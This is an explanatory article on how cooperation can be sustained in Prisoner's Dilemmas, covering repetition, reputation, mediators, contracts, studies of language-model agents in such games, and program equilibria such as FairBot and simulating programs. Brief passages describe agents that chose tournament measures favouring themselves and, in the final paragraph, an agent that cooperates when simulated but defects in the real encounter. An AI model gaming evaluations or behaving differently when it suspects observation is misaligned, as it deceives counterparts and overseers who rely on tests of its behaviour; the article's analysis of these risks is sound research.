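Suppose the same two players play repeatedly, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash described this strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

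A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 now, and 1 instead of 2 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). The gain of 1 is therefore no larger than the expected loss if

`δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2`

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people and AI agents in repeated dilemmas, gives the general threshold as the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection. Here the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

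The threat is also credible. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect from then on, and the best response is to defect too. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning they remain in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach.

Tit for tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the early 1980s, when it won two tournaments between computer programs. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperation gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, so the threshold is again 1/2. But if two players both use tit for tat, a single defection would make them take turns retaliating forever. Above the threshold, the victim would do better to keep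 cooperating, so this equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Tit for tat's success also depends on which strategies it plays against. In a later tournament modelled on Axelrod's, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

Repetition does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Suppose they know that the game will last ten rounds. Neither can be punished later for defecting in round ten, so both defect in that round. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The result is the same if both know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, even if the game will probably end sooner.

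People do not behave this way. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) analysed earlier experiments with a known last round and ran a new one. They found that the game's parameters strongly affected how much people cooperated at the start, although the backward argument predicts defection whatever the parameters are. One explanation is that a player who thinks the other might be using tit for tat can have good reason to cooperate until near the end. Another is that an agent too simple to count the rounds cannot plan to defect in the last one. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) cites Abraham Neyman's 1985 proof that limits on how complex strategies can be may support cooperation even in a game of fixed length.

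### The folk theorem and the choice among equilibria

Grim trigger can enforce much more than mutual cooperation. The folk theorem covers any average payoffs that the players could reach through some pattern of play, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. If the continuation probability is high enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs. James Friedman published an early version in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger one in 1986, with a technical condition for three or more players.

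In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest payoff a player can be forced to accept is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. The table lists four patterns that are equilibria when δ is 0.9, if the players respond to any departure from the pattern by defecting forever.

| Pattern of play | Row's long-run average | Column's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
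| The players take turns defecting alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperate, but Row alone defects every third round | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

Column puts up with the third pattern because 1.33 is better than 1. This works for any continuation probability above about 0.83.

Making cooperation an equilibrium therefore makes a vast number of other outcomes equilibria too. The theorem provides no rule for choosing among them, and players who choose different equilibria can do badly. Suppose Row follows the third pattern while Column uses grim trigger and expects both to cooperate in every round. Row defects in round three, as planned, Column retaliates, and both get 1 from then on. Each player's strategy is part of an equilibrium, but the two strategies belong to different equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that AI agents could fail in this way if each favours an equilibrium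 that is slightly better for itself.

Mutual cooperation is the natural choice in this example because it treats the players alike and gives each as much as any equal split could. Agents with different payoffs or options may have no obvious choice. A designer who controls both agents can specify which equilibrium they should play. For example, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes prompts that tell agents to cooperate and to answer exploitation with three rounds of retaliation and forgiveness.

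For two players, an equilibrium is easier to compute when a game is repeated than when it is played once. But Conitzer and Oesterheld note that standard learning algorithms tend to learn mutual defection even when cooperative equilibria exist.

Whether to risk cooperating also depends on what a player expects. Suppose the other player uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger gains δ/(1 − δ) − 1 against a grim trigger player and loses 1 against a constant defector. It is the better choice if

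`p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ`

At δ = 1/2, a player would have to be certain that the other will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. At δ = 2/3, a 50% chance is enough, and at δ = 0.8, a 25% chance is enough. Repetition has in effect turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, where both cooperation and defection are equilibria and which one the players reach depends on how much they trust each other.

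*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments with people and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium. But *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) found that cooperation prevails only under stricter conditions than those that make it an equilibrium. In the running example, even a continuation probability above 2/3 might not be enough for cooperation to prevail.

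### Reputation

Players who change partners every round cannot punish a defector themselves, but a reputation system can let later partners do it. If every later partner sees a defection and defects in response, the calculation is the same as for grim trigger, and the threshold is again 1/2.

Now suppose each later partner sees the record only with probability q, and otherwise cooperates. A player with a bad record does best to keep defecting, which brings 3 against a partner who has not seen the record and 1 against one who has. The average is 3 − 2q, and cooperation is worthwhile only if

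`q·δ ≥ 1/2`

With a continuation probability of 0.8, at least 62.5% of partners must see the record.

The record must also show whether a player defected to punish or to exploit. If Ann defects on Bob because Bob cheated someone else, a partner who sees only Ann's last move may punish her. Robert Sugden's "standing" rule of 1986 solves this problem because a player loses good standing only by defecting on someone who has it. To apply the rule, Ann's next partner needs to know about Bob's past as well as Ann's, which becomes difficult in large populations. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) emphasises that cooperation in such populations depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

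### Mediators and contracts

A mediator can make cooperation an equilibrium even if the players meet only once. Each player may delegate their choice to the mediator, whose plan is public. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects on that player's behalf. The table gives a player's payoffs.

| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
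|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than another choice, and it is the best choice if the other player also delegates. This depends on what the mediator does when only one player delegates. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and each player would do better to defect.

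A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 2. A player who defects on a cooperator then gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. A player therefore gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 would work, but a payment of 2 removes the externality because it equals the harm that defection does to the other player.

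The contract should take effect only if both players sign it. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not end up cooperating when each commits to payments unilaterally. The players also need something they can transfer. In the story of the caps, money would work, but a cap with sentimental value to its owner might be worth little to anyone else.

Tewolde and colleagues bring these methods together in one theorem. If all the players prefer an outcome to some equilibrium of the game, mediation and contracts can make the preferred payoffs achievable in a subgame perfect equilibrium. So can repetition, and reputation with full records, if the continuation probability is high enough. But the bad equilibria remain. If all the players defect, refuse to delegate and reject every contract, none of them would gain by changing strategy alone.

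### CoopEval

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested whether language models would use these opportunities. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three-player public goods game, a small Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to a second player. The second player doesn't see that choice and decides whether to share the returns. Each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

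The researchers tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They described the games without using their usual names. With repetition and reputation, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, and the models saw the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the players then voted on which to use.

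The table gives average payoffs on the study's scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which can be calculated from the payoffs because the average payoff in that game is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all models equally common |
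|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 77% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested | 41% |
| Reputation, with records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested | 36% |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 84% |

The newer models defected in the unmodified games whether or not they used reasoning. Each mechanism could in theory support full cooperation, and all of them helped, but by very different amounts. Repetition worked well in the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but achieved about a third of the possible gain in the other two games. Contracts achieved at least 70% of the possible gain in all four.

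Changing partners caused much of the drop in cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 77% with a fixed partner to 41% or less with a new one each round, and in the Traveler's Dilemma it almost vanished. Models punished defectors by defecting on them 80% to 100% of the time, but did not reward cooperators. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

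These results do not fit the theory of reputation. Records of past partners made cooperation rarer, although they should help by separating punishers from exploiters. When the models were shown only the partner's own record, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54% at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 32% at 0.9, where the theory predicts a rise. The researchers suspect that the models handle long records poorly.

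The simulation moved users to models with higher payoffs. In the unmodified games, this selection had removed the last cooperators. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it favoured cooperation instead and raised payoffs to at least 99% of the cooperative level. Models that reasoned correctly about the mechanism got higher payoffs and gained users, while GPT-4o, which sometimes randomised its choices to "stay unpredictable", lost users.

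This strongly supports the game theorists' answer, especially for repetition, which needs no outside authority. But selection was limited to six existing models, all from 2025 or earlier, and nobody trained an agent to exploit the mechanisms. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Both figures varied widely between runs.

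Contracts did much worse in a more realistic market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents completed 8,330 trades under mediation, which took a single action and cost nothing, but only 2,717 under contracts, which took several steps. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that most comparisons leave out what the mechanisms cost. Writing a good contract may also be hard when the parties are unequal. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents did poorly on bargaining tasks in asymmetric settings.

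### Longer memory

Retaliation requires memory, and a player with a longer memory can use every strategy available to a player with a shorter one. More memory therefore creates more possible equilibria, but does not determine which one the players reach. *The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, tested the effect of memory on seven open-weight models in the same four types of game by varying how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 0.99 probability of continuing after each round.

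Most models rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games when they saw no history of earlier rounds. Seeing one or two rounds usually raised cooperation a great deal. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw two rounds, and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

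A longer record is more likely to contain a defection. If each of two agents defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance that their record contains no defections is 96% after two rounds but only 20% after 80. An agent that treats any past defection as a reason for distrust will therefore usually find such a reason in a long record.

The researchers tested whether the content of the record or its length had reduced cooperation. In the trust game, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone was not the cause. Explicit reasoning often reduced cooperation further. In the game that was hardest for it, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned about 80 rounds of history and 100% of the time when it answered directly.

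The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and in the Traveler's Dilemma from 17% to 96%. This suggests that a designer can help agents reach a cooperative equilibrium. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Copies of such a model would do well together, but a defector could exploit them.

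### When nobody can change the game

Each of these remedies depends on conditions that may not hold. Repetition doesn't help if the players meet only once, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of nuclear war. An agent that someone sets up for one purchase and then deletes is in a similar position, unless its reputation attaches to its owner. Even with repetition, cooperation can be fragile. In a model by Catherine Moon and Conitzer, where news of a defection spreads through a social network, a gradual change in the parameters could suddenly take the group from full cooperation to none.

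Mediators and contracts work in single encounters, but someone has to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments. Two agents whose owners live under different legal systems may have no one to do this. Agents may also use an institution to their own advantage. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which agents settled a turf war with a performance tournament, and the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. Those with the power to change the game may not want cooperation, since cooperation between sellers can raise prices for everyone else.

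Finally, players cannot punish what they do not observe. Suppose a victim notices each defection only with probability q, and a defector carries on until caught. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation only if

`δ(1 + q) ≥ 1`

With a continuation probability of 0.8, catching a quarter of defections is enough to sustain cooperation. False alarms are a bigger problem than missed defections. If cooperation looks like defection in one round out of 20, permanent retaliation will begin after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody ever defects. Players can wait for stronger evidence before they retaliate. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) uses a statistical approach of this kind to extend the folk theorem to games with imperfect observation. But the evidence can also be biased. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies marketplaces where the platform sees only complaints, which don't reliably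 show whether a seller was honest.

Players who will meet only once can sometimes change the game themselves by taking turns giving up options, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call disarmament. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row might give up the ability to defect with a probability above 90%. This lowers Row's payoff by 0.1, but if Column then does the same, Row gains 0.2. The players could continue in small steps, as long as neither knows which step will be the last, since whoever took that step would only lose by it. Each must also be able to verify the other's steps. Software agents might do this by adding lines of code that rule out some strategies, provided that the other agent can read the code.

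## Agents that can read each other's programs

Agents that read each other's code before they choose can cooperate more directly than by disarming in small steps, because a designer can make one agent's cooperation depend on the other's code. Two such agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, without a mediator, a contract or later retaliation.

### The program game

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with $10,000 left to donate. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and a dollar spent on the other town's streets at 0. In units of $10,000, a fund gets 4 if both give to the climate, 3 if both clean streets, 5 if it alone cleans streets, and 2 if it alone gives to the climate. Subtracting 2 from each figure gives the payoffs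 of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The funds might publish their agents' code because donors demand it, or because outsiders can help find bugs.

It isn't obvious how an agent should use the other agent's code. If it predicts the other's action and plays a best response, it will always defect, because defecting is the best response to either action. Prediction also fails if each program predicts the other by running it, because neither ever finishes.

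Game theorists avoid these difficulties by analysing the designers' choice of program instead. In the program game, each player submits a program, each program reads the other's code and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs from those actions. If Row submits program p and Column submits program q, Row's program outputs p(q) and Column's outputs q(p). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the central idea in the 1980s.

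Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither responds to a change in the other. The program game adds equilibria to those of the original game but does not remove mutual defection.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this copy-checker, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits any other program, Column's program defects, and Row gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, instead of 2. The same holds for Column, so the two copy-checkers are in equilibrium.

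Defection is a dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a program that always defects is not a dominant program. In the formula `u_i = 1 − c_i + 2c_j`, a player who chooses an action controls only c_i, while a player who chooses a program can also affect c_j, because the other player's program reads it. Against a copy-checker, a player who switches from a copy to a program that defects gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 because the copy-checker then defects too.

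The copy-checker has to compare the other program with its own code. It can do this because a program can reproduce its own code without containing a complete copy of itself. *Program equilibrium* describes such a program, which Howard wrote in BASIC. It prints "Same Program" when it receives an identical program and "Different Program" otherwise.

This equilibrium is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the two programs is enough to make both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A copy-checker in Python would also defect against one in C++. A designer could add a list of acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance which programs to include. The two charitable funds' agents could not run identical code if each needed some code specific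 to its cause.

### The folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz proved that programs can support many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state the theorem as follows, with some restrictions on the programs to ensure that they halt. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

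1. The players could produce these payoffs in the original game with strategies that randomise independently, if they randomise at all.
2. Each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold them.

To construct such an equilibrium, each designer writes a program that checks whether the other players submitted the expected programs. If they all did, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player submitted a different program, it plays its part in holding that player to the minimax payoff.

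Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, when each program finds that the other is the one it expected, Row's always cooperates and Column's cooperates with probability 2/3. Row's expected payoff is then 1.33 and Column's is 2.33, both above the minimax payoff of 1. These match the average payoffs in a repeated game where Row always cooperates and Column defects every third round, but here the game is played only once.

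Programs can also improve on the traffic signal at the junction, which gave each car an expected payoff of 5. Each program can yield to the program it expects and push through against any other. Both cars then yield and get 6 each, while a car that switches to a different program gets at most 2. As with repeated games, there are many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one designers should choose.

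### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to make cooperation less dependent on exact wording. FairBot responds to what the other program does. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express claims about what a program outputs and about what arithmetic itself can prove.

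If everything provable in arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its opponent can therefore get at most 2, when both programs cooperate. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

But it isn't clear that they do cooperate. Each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and the other is in the same position. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then arithmetic can prove the statement. Writing □φ for "φ is provable",

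`if arithmetic proves (□φ → φ), then arithmetic proves φ`

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic could prove that 0 = 1 if it could prove the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true". This is surprising because "if φ is provable, then φ is true" looks harmless for any φ.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose arithmetic proves ψ. Then it also proves that ψ is provable, and these two results together give a proof of φ. This argument can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if ψ is provable, then φ is provable. By assumption, it also proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true. Together these give "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. Arithmetic therefore proves ψ, and by the first argument it also proves φ.

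Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true. Arithmetic can prove both facts from the programs' code.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and arithmetic can prove this too.
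4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The same argument does not work for mutual defection. A FairBot defects when its search fails. A proof that it defects rules out a successful search only if arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

The two programs don't have to be identical for the argument to hold. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or different formal systems for the proofs.

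FairBot has a clear weakness for a self-interested designer: it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof requires arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent, because PrudentBot often has to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail.

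### Proofs of limited length

FairBot in its original form could not actually play, because an unlimited search never ends if there is no proof to find. Critch analysed a version that looks only for proofs of fewer than k characters and defects if it finds none. Two such programs defect if k is too small for any relevant proof, but for large enough k they both find proofs and cooperate. One might expect both searches to reach the limit without success, since neither program has a rule for going first. Critch got the answer wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked.

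The two programs cooperate whenever k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length. Suppose we can prove in arithmetic that, for every k, a statement about k is true if it has a proof within a certain length, where this length grows fast enough with k. Then we can prove in arithmetic that the statement is true for every k above some threshold. The theorem also implies that two different programs will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, as long as their limits on proof length are large and allow for the length of the other's code.

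*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares this limited FairBot with its mirror image, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"). CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If it can only search proofs of at most 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

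Two CUPODs with a large proof-search limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The outcome depends more on what an agent does when it finds a proof than on what it does by default.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, for a specific proof system. They set up the system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in two programs therefore swaps the actions they play. CUPOD is FairBot with the actions swapped, so the two must do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect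 and CUPOD must cooperate. In the running dilemma, FairBot's player would get 3 and CUPOD's would get 0 for any proof limit the two programs share.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results by computer in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Agents built on Claude models wrote most of the formalisation, which is about 159,000 lines long. It also corrects an error by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They had stated that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. But a proof that the program defects also proves the conditional, because its "if" part is then false. The program would find this proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent when the limit on its proof search is large enough.

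Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program with itself, nine remain undecided because they depend on an open question in logic about how long a proof of consistency has to be. In each, one program has to prove that another's search will fail, and the proof may be longer than the first program's limit allows. The same question determines whether a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length cooperates with a copy of itself.

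It is also unknown how large k must be before two FairBots cooperate. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem. Critch and colleagues define the search as checking every possible string in alphabetical order, which would take far too long in practice. They expect their results to hold for practical verifiers too, which use shortcuts to find proofs.

### Simulating the other program

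A program can also find out what another program does by running it. Two programs that always ran each other would never finish, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple program that cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs the other program with its own code as input and copies the resulting action.

Suppose both players submit this program. Row's program may run Column's, which may run Row's, and so on. Each run has a chance e of stopping the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1 and has an average length of 1/e. With e = 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and about one chain in 23,000 is longer than 1,000 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it ran, so both programs always cooperate.

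To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose Row submits a different program, which cooperates with probability p against Column's. Column's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, and Row expects

`1 − p + 2(e + (1 − e)p) = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)p`

If e is below 1/2, Row's payoff is highest at p = 1, where Row gets 2. A program that always defects gets 1 + 2e, which is 1.02 when e is 0.01. At e = 1/2, Row would get 2 whatever it did, and above 1/2 Row would do better by defecting.

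Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, except that it responds to the other player's simulated action instead of their last move. The chain of simulations works like a repeated game in which the probability of another round is 1 − e. That explains the threshold, because tit for tat also needs a continuation probability of at least 1/2.

The table compares the programs' payoffs in the running dilemma when FairBot and CUPOD have large proof limits, PrudentBot has no proof limit, and the simulating program uses e = 0.01.

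| Program | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against itself | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulating program | 2 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Agents designed with quite different methods can therefore cooperate, although some other combinations of cooperative programs fail to.

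Simulation works less well with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − e, each run starts 2 − 2e new runs on average, so for small e the number of runs can grow without end. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this growth but may not provide enough information.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 points to everyone or take 8 points for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 points from one of them and give them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gets 11. This falls to 8 if player 1 penalises it, and to 5 if player 3 also stops giving. Defection is therefore unprofitable only if both other players punish it. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 was the original defector or was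 punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate, so every chain of simulations ends and each program can identify who defected first. These programs can achieve any payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

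### When agents see only part of the picture

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies agents that see only a single number measuring how different they are from each other.

In their main example, each player chooses a threshold θ, and the player's agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. Each agent observes |θ_1 − θ_2| plus its own random noise, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the true difference is 0, so the observed difference is never above 1 and both agents always cooperate.

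Suppose Row tries to defect more often by lowering its threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 1/2. Row's agent then cooperates with probability 1 − 2d. But the agents have also become less similar, so Column's agent cooperates with probability only 1 − d. In the running dilemma, Row expects

`1 − (1 − 2d) + 2(1 − d) = 2`

Row gains exactly as much from its own defections as it loses from Column's, so it has no reason to deviate. If a cooperator gave the other player 3 instead of 2, Row would lose by deviating. There is also an equilibrium in which both thresholds are 0 or less and both agents always defect.

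With the right measure, a single number for how different the players are can support as many outcomes as full access to code, even if that number can only be 0 or 1. Natural measures support fewer outcomes, which makes it easier for players to choose among them. In symmetric games with additive payoffs, such as the running dilemma, there is provably only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium under certain conditions on the measure, and it gives both players the same payoff.

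Learning to reach such an equilibrium is harder. In experiments, two neural networks that started with random policies and took turns learning to best-respond to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only after being pretrained to cooperate with copies of themselves and best-respond to random policies.

Duclaux and colleagues instead gave each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, with more weight on those similar to its real opponent. Similarity meant acting alike in one version and having similar code in the other. Each program had a caution level, and it cooperated if it assigned at least that probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. The researchers measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

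The researchers used eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With full transparency, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had partial cooperation and some had no cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used FairBot at least a ninth of the time. The researchers also simulated 1,000 populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, and all of them reached full cooperation. That result assumes one answer to the open question about consistency proofs. Under the other answer, about 96% would reach full cooperation.

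With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly at a threshold. When the caution level was 0.8 and similarity was measured by behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When the caution level was 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if similarity was measured by code. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency.

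These figures depend on the choice of eight programs, none of which was a defector designed to look like a cooperator. A theorem in the same paper shows why that omission matters. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that does something different but looks the same to the other program. Then every outcome of an equilibrium in which players do not randomise over programs is also a pure equilibrium of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Information about a program supports cooperation only if a program that defects looks different from one that cooperates.

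### Language models that read and write programs

Most recent AI agents are neural networks, whose policies consist of millions or billions of numbers. These are much harder to read than a few lines of code, and there is no clear way for another network to use them as input. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having language models write agents' policies as ordinary source code. At each step, a model read the other agent's current code and revised its own agent's code to respond better, using feedback on the agent's payoffs and on whether the code ran correctly.

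The method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first showing that language models can act as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested the models in games with visible source code, in work presented at a 2025 conference.

Success in coordination games is only weak evidence that such agents would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a coordination game, a best response to the other agent's code usually helps both players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether it helps both depends on the other agent's program. The best response to FairBot is to cooperate, but the best response to any program that ignores its opponent is to defect. If both agents start with unconditional programs, repeated best responses lead to mutual defection. To reach cooperation, one agent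 has to write a conditional program first, and it gains nothing from doing so until the other agent responds.

### Whether real agents are readable

Some agents nearly meet the theory's assumptions. Smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically, may have code that anyone can inspect. Critch and colleagues also apply the theory to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. But bylaws leave room for interpretation, and nobody can run a company in advance, the way one can run a program, to see what it will do.

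For an agent based on a large neural network, simulation is more realistic than proof. As Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output, but a program that has a copy of the network can run it. Each run takes computing time. Raising e from 0.01 to 0.4 would shorten the average chain from 100 runs to 2.5, but the simulating program would get only 0.6 against an unconditional defector, which would get 1.8.

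Simulation also works only if the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real encounter. An agent that could tell the difference could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real encounter. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider agents that others can simulate accurately and that therefore can't be sure whether they are in a simulation. Real agents may have clues, such as the time of day or whether a payment goes through.

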